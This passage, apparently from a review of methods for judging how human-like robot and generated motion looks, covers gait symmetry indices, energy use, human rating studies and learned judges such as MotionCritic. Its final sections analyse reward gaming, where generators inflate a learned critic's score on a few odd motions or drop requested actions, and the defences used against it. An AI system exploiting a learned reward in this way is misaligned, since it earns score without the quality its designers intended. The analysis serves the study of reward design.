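The signs of the angles could cause an even larger error. In a perfectly symmetric person, each foot might tilt between 2 degrees inwards and 6 degrees outwards. If the software counts tilts to the left as positive for both feet, the left foot moves between −2 and 6 degrees and the right between −6 and 2. The formula compares the largest angle on the left with the largest on the right, and the smallest with the smallest, so this person also has an index of 1. Sideways and twisting movements of the hips would have the same problem. Feng and colleagues converted the human data to the robot's coordinates, and their formula includes no step that reverses the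 signs on one side. It is unclear whether their program reverses them, but if it doesn't, that would explain why scores are near zero at the knee and high elsewhere.

Either explanation would also affect the robot's index. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed with the best score in the table, angle asymmetry makes up 58% of the robot's combined cost, and healthy people also do badly on that measure. The separate results for each joint are more trustworthy than the total.

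### Torque, timing and matched speeds

The robot had no force sensors under its feet, so the researchers took an abrupt change in ankle angle as the moment of landing. For people, they used the moment when the right heel stopped moving. If the two methods place the landing 5% of a stride apart, two otherwise identical smooth curves that repeat once per stride have a correlation of 0.95, and two that repeat twice per stride have a correlation of 0.81. Landings are probably hardest to detect from the ankle at low speeds, where the robot's ankle curve loses its usual shape. Some of the poor similarity in slow walking could therefore come from cutting the strides at the wrong points.

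If the software overestimates a knee torque by 20% throughout, the calculated work rises by 20%, but the correlations don't change. The human torques are also estimates.

Walking at the same speed also demands more of a smaller body. If the G1's legs are about 0.6 metres long and a person's are 0.9, the robot walking at 1 metre per second has the same Froude number as a person walking at 1.22. The database contains human walking at 1.2 and 1.25 metres per second, so researchers could redo the comparison using those speeds. They could also compare work per metre instead of work per stride. If the robot's strides are two-thirds as long as a person's, an ankle that matches a human ankle's work per metre does a third less work per stride. Comparing work per stride would then exaggerate the ankle's weakness and understate the knee's excess work.

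Another difference is that the people walked on a treadmill and the robot walked on a floor. The human database also includes walking on level ground at three self-selected speeds. Using GDAF to compare the people's floor and treadmill walking would indicate how much the surface matters, and comparing each person with the other 21 would give a normal range. Feng and colleagues report neither comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 0.29 is close to an ordinary person's score.

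The tests also covered only one robot model with one controller, and a different controller might well change which joints do the work. The paper calls the motion of modern humanoids "visually human-like", but nobody rated the videos, so the scores provide no evidence that the robot looked more natural at 1.5 metres per second than at 0.5.

### Energy use on the floor

Choi and colleagues measured the cost of transport of a physical G1 over 38 walks totalling 258 metres. They estimated distance from joint angles and motion sensors. In simulated walks, this method recovered 91 to 100% of the true distance. An estimate 9% too short makes the calculated cost of transport 10% too high.

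The results for forward walking were close to those in simulation:

| Training | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.589 | 0.581 |
| Early energy programme | 0.562 | 0.555 |
| Discriminator | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.489 | 0.436 |

The four methods rank in the same order on the physical robot as in simulation. The values are also close, but this may be partly luck, because the physical robot always had a commanded speed of 1.2 metres per second, while the simulated one had a range of commands. Each simulated figure is also an average over three policies, while each physical figure comes from one.

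These measurements cannot establish small differences because the distance was estimated. Without the discriminator, the early programme saved 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials and less than the possible error in distance. With the discriminator, it saved 16.3% moving forwards and 17.0% moving sideways, but nothing moving backwards. Distance error alone cannot explain the two larger savings, though a second policy trained in the same way might save more or less.

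### Using the indices in training

Feng and colleagues propose minimising some of their indices directly during training, in particular the work asymmetry and the symmetry index of the ankle and subtalar joints. They also suggest using the indices to choose among trained policies.

A robot that stands still with both legs in the same pose scores 0 for both kinds of asymmetry and 1 for work divergence. Its correlation with human walking is undefined because nothing moves. If this is set to 0, the combined cost is 0.275, lower than the walking robot's at any of the five tabulated speeds. A reward for speed would rule out standing still, but not hopping forwards on both feet. A perfectly even hop with a correlation of 0 and a work divergence of 1 also has a combined cost of 0.275.

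The sign problem would make training on the symmetry index worse. If the program counts tilts to the left as positive for both feet, the index of the subtalar joints reaches 0 when both feet tilt to the left together. Training would then reward a lopsided gait as if it were symmetric. Using the index to select among finished policies is less risky because they haven't learned to exploit it, but a designer would still need to fix the signs first.

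### Telling people from humanoids

A classifier can compare people with many robots at once, without a hand-written formula. *I-Robot* (2026) presents one for forensic use. Some commercial humanoids can pass for people in ordinary clothes, so surveillance footage of a dressed robot could give someone a false alibi. The classifier has to recognise the robot from its movement alone.

The HvH (HumanVsHumanoid) dataset covers 38 humanoid platforms and 11 kinds of action that both people and robots perform. The accompanying network has one branch that receives the sequence of body poses and another that receives the change from each pose to the next. It learns how much weight to give each part of the two branches when it combines them.

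The second branch should help with faults that hardly change the pose. The one-degree knee tremor in the earlier example moves the knee through only a thirtieth of the stride's angle, but reaches a third of the stride's peak speed.

*I-Robot* reports that this network consistently outperformed standard sequence and skeleton classifiers. A network can outperform others and still have low accuracy, so this result doesn't show how easy the robots are to recognise.

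If a classifier does better than chance on people and robots that were not in its training data, the pose sequences must differ consistently between the two groups, but the difference need not be a fault in the movement. Limb proportions could be enough, unless the researchers convert every body to the same skeleton. Even a difference in the movement itself need not be unnatural, since software can also recognise individual people by their walk.

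The difference could even come from the software that finds poses in video. Young and Roberts (2025) found in *Robots Watching Robots* that OpenPose, a program for locating people's joints in images, works poorly on humanoids because their shape, symmetry and appearance differ from a person's. They trained a separate model for the G1 on 8,410 images.

Suppose such a program misplaces a knee in 5% of frames for robots and 0.1% for people. In 64-frame clips, 96% of the robot clips contain at least one error, compared with 6% of the human clips. A classifier that labels a clip as a robot whenever it contains an error would be right 95% of the time, even if the robots moved exactly like people.

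Researchers could rule out much of this by recording people and robots with equally accurate motion capture, converting both to one skeleton, and testing the classifier on robot models that were not in its training data. High accuracy would then be good evidence that the robots and people move differently, though the difference could be as small as two degrees at the ankle, which no viewer would notice.

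## How well the measures agree with human ratings

To find out how often the measures agree with viewers, researchers show people short clips of motion and compare their judgments with the scores.

### How researchers collect judgments

On a rating scale, each viewer gives each clip a number, for example from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human-like). Researchers can then average the ratings and compare clips that no one saw side by side. But people use scales differently, so one viewer's 3 may be another's 4.

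In a forced choice, viewers see several clips together and pick the best. This avoids differences in how people use numerical scales, but it only ranks the clips. Someone who prefers one clip to another may still find both very bad. Researchers can also use the answers to identify participants who aren't paying attention. Hafner and colleagues excluded one of their 50 online participants for regularly naming the same gait as both the most and the least natural.

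In an indistinguishability test, viewers judge whether a motion came from a person or a machine, and the machine passes if they do no better than guessing. If there are too few answers, a machine can pass even when viewers can sometimes tell the difference. With 100 answers, guessing usually produces between 40 and 60 correct ones, so a score of 58 would count as a pass even if viewers really could answer correctly slightly more than half the time.

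### Why the results are on different scales

Studies that ask viewers to choose between two clips usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the clip the viewer preferred also has the better score. Guessing gives 50%. Studies that use rating scales report a correlation between scores and ratings, often Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the clips by score with their order by rating. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

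An accuracy of 65% may sound better than a correlation of 0.5, but it is worse. If scores and ratings are jointly normally distributed with correlation $r$, the accuracy on randomly chosen pairs is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.45 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, a correlation of 0.5 to 67%, and a correlation of 0.89 to 85%.

The conversion is only rough because researchers don't choose their pairs at random. If every pair contains the best of four clips, the clips differ more in quality than usual and are easier to order. If both clips show the same action, a measure can't gain accuracy from the fact that robots walk better than they jump. Agreement also depends on whether a measure has to predict one person's choice or the average of many people's ratings, which is less erratic.

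To calculate a correlation across models, researchers average the scores and ratings of all the clips from each program, or model, and correlate the averages. This correlation can be much higher than the one across single clips. Suppose a measure and the ratings agree perfectly on how good each model is, but the models differ by a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Among clips from the same model, scores and ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 point and vary independently of each other. The correlation is then 0.04 across single clips but 0.92 across averages of 280 clips, because averaging cancels most of the variation within each model. Such a measure could help a designer choose between two controllers but would be useless for finding a bad stride.

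### Picking the best of four clips

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, collected answers to 18,260 multiple-choice questions in a dataset called MotionPercept. Each question shows four 2.5-second animated clips that a program generated from the same instruction, such as "walk" or "throw". Ten adults answered without seeing the instruction. They could also answer that all four clips were good or all were bad, but only 2.3% of the questions ended without a choice.

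To measure agreement, all ten annotators answered the same 312 questions. They were unanimous on 82% of them, and any two annotators chose the same option about 90% of the time. Their training probably contributed to this agreement. They received guidelines, with video examples, for rejecting clips with jitter, sliding feet, twisted limbs or body parts that pass through each other. An expert also checked a tenth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo the batch if their choices matched the expert's less than 90% of the time.

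Each question about the best clip yields three pairs, which compare the chosen clip with each of the others. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen clip scored better. The last column covers clips from a second program, for which a different person picked the worst clip instead of the best.

| Measure | All actions | Walking only | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-spectrum similarity to a recording | 52% | – | 52% |
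| Foot-floor penetration | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| Joint position error against a recording | 63% | 69% | 58% |
| Acceleration | 64% | 78% | 67% |
| Physical foot contact | 65% | 78% | 66% |
| Jerk | 65% | – | 66% |
| Person-ground contact | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| MotionCritic (learned judge) | 85% | 94% | 81% |

Power-spectrum similarity compares how strongly each frequency is present in the generated clip and in one recording of the same action. It matched human ratings barely better than guessing, perhaps because there are many good ways to throw a ball and the generated clip wasn't meant to reproduce that particular recording. Foot-floor penetration measures only one fault, so it can't rank two clips that both lack it.

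Acceleration agreed with viewers more often on walking (78%) than on running (62%) or jumping (53%). A jump needs sharp accelerations, so a low value may mean only that the figure hardly left the ground. Physical foot contact, which relates the acceleration of the body's centre of mass to the contact of the feet with the ground, also fell to 52% on jumping. Both measures seem reasonably useful for comparing walks, but they become unreliable when the movement is abrupt.

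Even the walking results may overstate how well these measures agree with human ratings. The annotators were told to reject jitter and drifting feet, so some agreement with measures of smoothness and contact was built into the task. The clips are also animations that no simulated body had to carry out. Jitter and sliding are typical faults of programs that generate such animations, whereas a policy trained in a physics simulator is more likely to crouch or take tiny steps. Wang and colleagues did not test any measure of energy use or left-right symmetry.

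### A judge trained on people's choices

MotionCritic is a neural network that Wang and colleagues trained on 46,740 pairs from MotionPercept. It gives each clip $x$ a score $C(x)$, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x_{\text{better}})-C(x_{\text{worse}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a viewer prefers the first clip. A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 1 means 73% and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only differences between scores enter the training, so a score on its own does not say how far a motion is from human movement.

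MotionCritic matched human ratings on 85% of pairs, far more than the other measures, but people predict each other's ratings better. If two annotators agree on 90% of the questions, one annotator's choices correctly predict about 93% of the other's pairs, with a coin toss for pairs that those choices don't settle. On walking clips, MotionCritic also reached about 93%.

Part of the network's accuracy comes from learning the habits of particular annotators. When Wang and colleagues retrained it so that no annotator appeared in both the training and the test data, its accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. It was most reliable when the two scores it gave a pair were far apart. The scores differed by an average of 4.8 in the pairs it ordered correctly and 1.8 in those it got wrong.

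The hand-written measures add almost nothing to MotionCritic. A classifier that combined acceleration, jerk and the two contact measures got 67% of pairs right without MotionCritic and 82% with it. The measures also tended to fail on the same pairs as MotionCritic, so they would not help much in catching its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also compared generated clips with the motion capture recordings used to train the program that generated them. Viewers preferred the generated clip in 62.5% of 120 pairs and the recording in 15.8%, and found the rest about equal. The recordings, from the HumanAct12 dataset, have quality problems, so viewers would not necessarily have preferred generated clips that resembled them more closely.

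### Fréchet distance and whole models

Voas and colleagues asked online workers to rate 1,400 clips from 0 to 4, once for naturalness and once for faithfulness to a written description. The clips came in equal numbers from four text-to-motion programs and from recordings of people, and three workers rated each one. The researchers included test clips they had already rated, leaving out any whose right rating seemed too subjective, and discarded the work of anyone whose ratings differed too much from theirs.

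Across models, the Fréchet distance correlated −0.27 with ratings of naturalness and −0.71 with ratings of faithfulness. Negative values indicate agreement, because a smaller distance should go with a higher rating. The difference may arise because the features came from a network trained to match motions with descriptions. Such features may capture that someone is kicking but not how natural the kick looks.

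The evidence is weak because the study compares at most five models. With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a measured value of −0.27 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.93 and 0.80. The models also date from 2022, and later ones may have different faults. The study is a good reason not to assume that the Fréchet distance measures naturalness, but it does not establish that the two are unrelated.

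The same data include a real example of the gap between models and clips. The difference in how much the pelvis moves around in the generated clip and in the recording had a correlation with naturalness of −0.91 across models but 0.01 across single clips. Among the existing measures, the error in joint positions relative to the pelvis had the strongest correlation on single clips, at −0.25. By the formula above, that is an accuracy of about 58%, close to the 63% for joint position error in MotionPercept.

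In a later test of the Fréchet distance, Wang and colleagues sorted 1,190 recordings into five equal groups by MotionCritic score and asked five new viewers to compare clips from different groups. The viewers' preferences followed the MotionCritic scores and not the Fréchet distances. However, the test favored MotionCritic because the researchers had formed the groups to differ as much as possible in MotionCritic score.

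Voas and colleagues also built a learned metric called MoBERT. After they fitted it to the human ratings, its correlation with naturalness was 0.53 on single clips and 0.99 across models. In MotionPercept, though, it ordered only 49% of pairs correctly, which is no better than chance, and only 19% for clips of people lifting a dumbbell. The two studies used different programs and instructions, and a learned metric can evidently fail when either changes.

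### Rating people and robots on one scale

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HHMotion, a dataset of 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots. The clips cover 15 kinds of action and 11 robot models, and much of the robot footage comes from trade shows and a robot sports competition in 2025. To hide metal shells and exposed joints, the researchers used software to estimate the pose in every frame and displayed all the motions on the same plain human body.

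Thirty people rated every clip from 0 to 5 for human-likeness, which took each of them nearly 17 hours. After the researchers removed five inconsistent raters, the averages included:

| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | – |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | – |

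Even people score about a point below the maximum when walking, so a robot's score needs to be compared with a human score. Robots' scores were much closer to people's for walking than for running. Robots also scored lower when standing than when walking, although a measure of smoothness would suggest the opposite.

The simulated robots replay recordings of people that Unitree had converted to fit its robots' bodies. A replayed human run scored 1.28 points below the filmed people. Real robots scored 2.26 points below them, so more than half of that gap could come from the robot's proportions, the conversion or the pose software, and the rest from the controller. This division is rough because the simulated and real robots weren't performing the same runs.

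The raters scored the clips but did not have to say whether each showed a person or a robot, so the study is not an indistinguishability test, despite its name. Their scores allow a rough estimate of how well they would have done on such a test. A typical rater's score differed from the group's average by about 1 point. If that were the only source of variation, one rater would rate a filmed person higher than a robot slightly more than 80% of the time for walking and about 95% for running.

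The raters in *Towards Motion Turing Test* agreed with each other much less than the annotators of MotionPercept did. The paper's supplement reports that the 25 retained raters had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the group's mean scores. Since each rater's own scores are part of that mean, the scores of two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.27. An average over 25 people is still dependable, because a second group of the same size would probably produce averages that correlate with the first group's at about 0.9. But a score from one or two raters, such as a research team judging its own robot, is unreliable.

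The rating tasks probably explain the difference in agreement between the two studies. MotionPercept annotators compared four versions of one action and had a list of faults to look for. Raters in the Motion Turing Test had to rate a dance and a table tennis stroke on the same scale. These raters were all students or researchers in their twenties, so other people may judge human-like movement differently.

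### Learned judges of human-likeness

Li and colleagues trained a network called PTR-Net to predict a clip's average rating from its sequence of poses, using 80% of the clips for training and the rest for testing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ratings and an average error of 0.58 points. A correlation of 0.68 corresponds to picking the higher-rated clip in about 75% of random pairs. It is higher than the 0.55 of a typical rater, so the network may predict the group's opinion better than one of its members would.

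General-purpose models that accept video did much worse without special training. The scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.23 with human ratings, depending on the prompt. It did best when the prompt made it assess fluency, coordination and stability before giving a score. Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same score, so its correlation is undefined. Newer models might do better.

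PTR-Net's correlation of 0.68 does not show that it can rank robot gaits, because half the clips show people, who nearly always have higher average ratings. If every human clip were rated above every robot clip, a program that gave 1 to every person and 0 to every robot would reach a rank correlation of 0.87. The overlap in the real ratings would lower this figure, but telling people from robots could still account for much of the 0.68. The correlation among robot walks alone would be more useful to a designer, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

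PTR-Net predicted a score of 4.25 for XPeng's IRON, a robot that was not in the dataset. People gave it 4.36, which is higher than the average for filmed people walking. This is encouraging about both the network's accuracy and the robot's gait, but it is only one example.

Like joint error measured relative to the pelvis, PTR-Net can't detect sliding feet, because it removes the body's movement through the room before scoring a clip.

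### People who imitate robots

Some of the human clips in HHMotion show volunteers deliberately copying the stiffness of humanoid robots. The ratings of these clips partly overlapped with those of the robot clips, and in some pairs of dance clips the person and the robot had nearly identical scores. Human motion can therefore score low on human-likeness. The raters were judging whether a motion looked typical of people, and they could not reliably tell whether a person or a robot had produced it.

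Li and colleagues conclude that true human-likeness also involves intention and adaptability. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that some people move stiffly and viewers who see only the motion rate it as stiff. Ratings should work this way when the goal is to judge whether a gait looks natural.

### What pose estimation may remove

Raters in the Motion Turing Test saw the output of GVHMR, a program that estimates the pose of people in video, rather than the robot's actual joint angles. The supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* compares four such programs on 50 robot videos with hand-marked joints. GVHMR was the most accurate, with an average error of 28 pixels, against 58 to 66 for the others.

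A small tremor would be hard to detect at that level of accuracy. One degree of movement at the knee shifts the foot of a 1.3-metre robot by roughly 6 millimetres, which is less than 3 pixels if the robot fills 600 pixels of the image's height. Much of the average error may be a steady offset, which would not hide a tremor, but any smoothing by the software would hide one. A program designed for people may also record a robot's odd posture as the nearest human one.

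The researchers then inspected 1,110 candidate clips frame by frame and removed those with tracking jitter, distorted bodies or physiologically implausible poses. A robot that really trembled, or bent its joints in ways that people can't, could produce the same symptoms. Removing these clips was necessary to keep software errors out of the ratings, but it probably also removed some of the worst robot motion, so the gap between people and robots could be larger than the table shows.

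Tracking errors can also lower the robots' ratings. GVHMR may make more errors on robots than on people, as OpenPose does, and raters would then mistake those errors for flaws in the robot's movement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fitting robots to a human body introduces some errors. To measure the effect, researchers could record the joint angles of a few robots directly, display the recorded motion on the same plain body, and check whether the ratings change.

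### The displayed body changes the rating

The same movement can also get a different rating on a different body. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reality Check* with the gestures people make while speaking. They applied identical joint rotations to seven digital bodies, from a stick figure to a photorealistic person, and blurred the faces. Each of 180 participants saw one kind of body and rated motion capture and computer-generated gestures for human-likeness.

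Viewers rated motion capture higher than generated motion on every body, but the gap was 2.65 standard deviations on the photorealistic body and only 0.88 on the stick figure. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the motion capture would exceed one of the generated motion about 97% of the time on the photorealistic body and 73% of the time on the stick figure.

Sound also affected the ratings. When Du and colleagues combined motion capture with speech from a different moment, participants rated the movement as less human-like, although they had been told to ignore the speech. The researchers therefore had 164 other people compare the two kinds of motion side by side without sound. The stick figure again made the difference hardest to see. Results for the photorealistic body and a simpler textured one did not differ significantly.

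These were gestures by standing figures, so the numbers may not apply to walking. If the general effect still holds for walking, a gait that looks fine on a stick figure could look wrong on a realistic body. Voas and colleagues had already avoided stick figures for this reason and rendered their clips with skin, walls and floor textures. Even when studies use similar rating scales, their ratings are therefore not comparable unless the displayed bodies are also similar.

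### Energy and symmetry compared with ratings

None of the large rating studies includes cost of transport or a symmetry index. The direct evidence on these measures comes from small experiments.

In *Perception of gait patterns that deviate from normal and symmetric biped locomotion*, Handžić and Reed (2015) studied how asymmetric a gait can be before observers notice an impairment. They generated the walks with a model of a passive dynamic walker, which let them change the gait systematically. A real person given a weight or a stiff knee brace would compensate in other ways, and viewers might respond to those changes instead. They also point out that a gait can work well without looking normal, as with some artificial legs.

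An experiment of this kind could set a cut-off for symmetry scores based on what viewers notice. The cut-off would probably depend on which quantity is compared, since a difference in step length may be easier to see than an equal percentage difference in stance time.

For cost of transport, Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, provide both energy figures and ratings for the same three gaits. They trained a simulated humanoid, 1.62 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms, with different amounts of reward for imitating a reference walk. The reference came from a mathematical optimisation and not from motion capture. Fifty-one people, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, watched one video of each gait and rated it on a five-point scale:

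| Training reward | Naturalness | Coordination of legs and upper body | Cost of transport, absolute work | Cost of transport, positive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Imitation and other terms | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| No imitation | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The paper describes the ratings as medians, but the median of 51 whole-number ratings must be a whole number, so the figures are perhaps averages or combine several questions. The printed formula for the last column adds $mgD$ to the energy before dividing by $mgD$, which would make every value greater than 1. The table presumably follows the description in the text instead, which counts only positive work.

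The gait that people rated least natural had the highest cost of transport under both versions of the measure. It was jerky and kept the body low, which put a large load on the knees. The order of the other two gaits depends on how the researchers count braking. With positive work, the order of all three matches the ratings exactly, but with absolute work, the gait rated second most natural is the most economical. The exact match is not strong evidence, because a random ordering of three gaits would agree with the ratings one time in six.

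After a sideways or forward push to the torso, the robot stayed upright only 25% of the time with the gait rated most natural, compared with 58% with the gait rated least natural. The gait rated most natural also could not reach the commanded speed of 1 metre per second.

In the spine experiment by Hafner and colleagues, the most efficient version came only third for naturalness. People's preferences also depended on the gait. A version that controlled the spine's stiffness came fourth overall, but first when the robot was trotting.

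Energy use seems to identify clearly bad gaits, but there is little evidence that it can rank acceptable ones. A convincing test would need many more gaits. If the true correlation between cost of transport and average ratings were −0.5, a study would need about 29 gaits at the same speed to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

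## What happens when a learned judge of naturalness becomes the reward

MotionCritic's scores match viewers' judgments far more often than the hand-written measures do, which is a reason to use them as a training reward too. However, training changes the motions that MotionCritic scores, and its accuracy on the old motions may not hold for the new ones.

### From human choices to a training signal

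Once a judge has learned from people's choices, the designer freezes it and uses it to train the generator or policy that produces the motion. In each round of training, this model produces motions, the judge scores them, and the program adjusts the model to raise the scores.

An animation generator and its judge are both neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change in each joint angle would alter the score, and from that how to adjust the generator's parameters. A policy in a physics simulator usually receives the score as a reward and has to learn by trial and error which motor commands raise it.

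The zero point of the judge's scale also causes a problem when training a policy. Only differences between scores matter while the judge learns, but if its scores serve as a reward at every step, adding 10 to all of them would give the policy 10 more reward for each step before it falls. The policy could then gain more reward by staying upright than by walking well.

### Why search makes errors matter more

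Wang and colleagues measured MotionCritic's 85% accuracy on 5,823 pairs of clips from the same program that supplied its training data. By the rough conversion used earlier, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.89 between score and perceived quality, so quality accounts for about 79% of the variation in scores. If the rest were ordinary random error, about a fifth of any gain in score would bring no improvement in quality, however extensively the generator searched, and a designer could accept that loss.

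Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one clip in 10,000 contains an odd pose that the judge scores 20 points too high. The test pairs contain about 7,800 clips, so the pose would probably appear in them once or not at all, and the measured accuracy would still be 85%. Training for a high score would then make the generator produce the pose more and more often, because nothing else scores as high.

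MotionCritic seems to have weak spots. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to real recordings, the scores fell, as they should, but they also changed very steeply close to natural motion, a pattern the researchers call "bumpy". This sensitivity helps the network detect subtle faults, but it also means that a tiny change to a motion can shift its score a lot without good reason. In early fine-tuning runs, some generators inflated the scores of a few specific motions, which raised the average while overall performance got worse. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding score increases above 12, roughly the highest score among the recordings.

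### The penalty for drifting from the original model

The usual protection is to charge the new model for producing motions that the original model rarely produced. If $p_0$ is the original model's distribution of motions and $p$ the new one's, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_p\,[C(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_0),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

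where $C(x)$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 if the two models are identical. The best solution has a simple form:

$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{C(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model produces the odd pose once in a million clips, and the judge scores it 20 points above everything else. With $\beta=1$, the factor $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the pose makes up 99.8% of the new model's output. With $\beta=4$, the factor is only 148 and the pose remains very rare. But the stronger penalty also limits real improvements. If one motion deserves 3 points more than another, its likelihood relative to the other increases 20 times with $\beta=1$, but only about 2 times with $\beta=4$.

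*EasyTune* (2026) fine-tunes a model that generates motion from text. After too much training on a score for matching the text, a model told to make a person lift the right foot and set it down may produce someone who lifts the foot continuously. The paper reports that a KL penalty reduces such failures.

Wang and colleagues' penalty instead compares each new motion with the output of the previous training step, so it limits how fast the generator changes but not how much it can change in 800 steps. A separate update at every step ties the generator to human recordings by repeating its ordinary training on motion capture.

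### Fine-tuning a generator with MotionCritic

The generator, MDM, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in 1,000 small steps until a motion remains. Wang and colleagues took a version that had already trained for 350,000 steps on the 12 kinds of action in HumanAct12. In each fine-tuning step, they stopped the noise removal at a random point between steps 700 and 900, where the score rises fastest, and made the model predict the finished motion in one jump. MotionCritic scored the prediction, and the program adjusted the model to reduce

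$$L=L_{\text{MDM}}+0.001\,\sigma(12-C)+L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $L_{\text{MDM}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\sigma$ is the function that turns score differences into probabilities. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\sigma$, which would reward low scores and is presumably a slip.)

They checked the generator every 100 steps. Five volunteers who had not supplied any of the critic's training data compared clips from five of the versions side by side. In the table, "action recognised" is the share of clips in which a separate network detects the requested action. Lower values are better for the Fréchet distance and the foot-contact measure.

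| Fine-tuning step | Critic score | Fréchet distance | Action recognised | Physical foot contact (× 1,000) | Raters preferred it to step 0 / preferred step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.95 | – |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 98% | 1.0 | 56% / 39% |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 1.2 | 58% / 33% |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 1.3 | 72% / 25% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 1.7 | not rated |
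| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 1.2 | 75% / 17% |

The critic score rose by 4.4 points up to step 600, with little apparent downside. It peaked at step 700, but the Fréchet distance tripled and the generator began to omit the requested actions. By step 800, the share of clips with an unrecognised action was six times that at step 0. Raters still preferred clips from step 800 to those from step 0 in three-quarters of comparisons.

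All the published preference shares are multiples of 1/36, so there were probably 36 comparisons for each pair of versions. If so, step 800 beat step 0 by 27 to 6, with 3 ties, which is very unlikely to be chance. Step 200 beat step 0 by only 20 to 14, which could easily be chance, although the critic score had already made most of its gain by then. Between steps 600 and 800, the critic score barely changed, yet raters preferred step 800 by 24 to 9. The critic score improved over training and raters preferred the later versions, but the score was a poor guide to how much better the motion looked at any given step.

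### Better-looking motion or lost actions

One reading of the last two rows is that the Fréchet distance is a poor measure of quality. Viewers often preferred MDM's clips to the HumanAct12 recordings even before fine-tuning, so a generator whose output moves further from those recordings may well be improving. Wang and colleagues take this view and conclude that their critic matches human judgment more closely than the distance does.

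Alternatively, the motions may look better partly because some no longer show the requested action. MotionCritic receives only the motion, not the instruction, so a smooth walk can earn a high score when the instruction was "throw". The raters could not see the instruction either. Variation among clips of the same action also rose, from 2.15 at the start to 3.04 at step 800, as expected if some clips no longer showed that action.

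The distance and the recognition rate are not fully independent evidence for this second reading, because the standard HumanAct12 tests compute both with the same network. An unfamiliar but correct way of throwing could both raise the distance and lower the recognition rate.

However, lost actions cannot explain most of the preference. Even if all the unrecognised clips at step 800 (12% of the total) won their comparisons only because they showed an easier action, the other 88% would still have won about 72% of theirs. The most likely explanation is that most motions did look better and roughly one in ten lost its action. Raters who saw the instruction could settle this by judging naturalness and the action separately.

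Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning does not conflict with the other measures, citing step 600 as an example. They claim that action accuracy improved there, but it is 0.98 both before fine-tuning and at step 600. The foot-contact measure was 37% worse at step 600 and 79% worse at step 700. This may not matter much for animation, since the measure agrees only moderately with viewers' judgments, but a robot needs physically plausible contact to stay upright.

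They also warn against using the critic as both a training loss and an evaluation measure. By that rule, the critic score in the table confirms only that the training worked, and the evidence for better motion comes from the five volunteers.

### Robots trained on a language model's preferences

Fine-tuning MDM changes an animation that no simulated body has to carry out. The nearest equivalent for a legged robot comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, who trained a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 entirely on preferences from a language model. GPT-5-mini received pairs of movements as lists of numbers and answered separately which was better at following the commanded speed, keeping the body stable and moving smoothly. A network with one output for each criterion learned to predict the answers, and a weighted sum of the outputs gave a score $S$ for every state of the robot.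 The reward was the change in that score:

$$r_t=S(s_t)-S(s_{t-1})$$

Adding 10 to every score leaves this reward unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point does no harm.

Over five training runs on each of four terrains, the policies followed speed commands about as well as policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward, and sometimes better. Asking the language model separately about speed, stability and smoothness seems to have helped. Its answers matched the expert's formulas in 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, while its answers to a single overall question matched the full expert reward in only 63%.

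Chen and colleagues also tested LAPP, an earlier method that relies on one overall preference. LAPP normally supplements a hand-written reward, and without one it failed to produce a useful policy. They also describe DAPPER, which uses a vision-language model (a network that accepts both images and text) to promote stable walking.

The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to move from a model's preferences alone. It provides little evidence about naturalness, because the "smoothness" question covered mainly changes in the motor commands and stumbling, and nobody rated the gaits.

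### Vision-language models as judges of gait

*PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o's scores of a simulated humanoid's gait as part of the reward. After every 200,000 training steps, the program sent GPT-4o a 12-frame clip and asked for a score from 0 to 10 based on knee use, the symmetry of the leg swing and balance. Each clip lasted 0.4 seconds, less than half of an ordinary human stride. A second part of the reward penalised fast joint movement and adjusted its own weights between phases of training.

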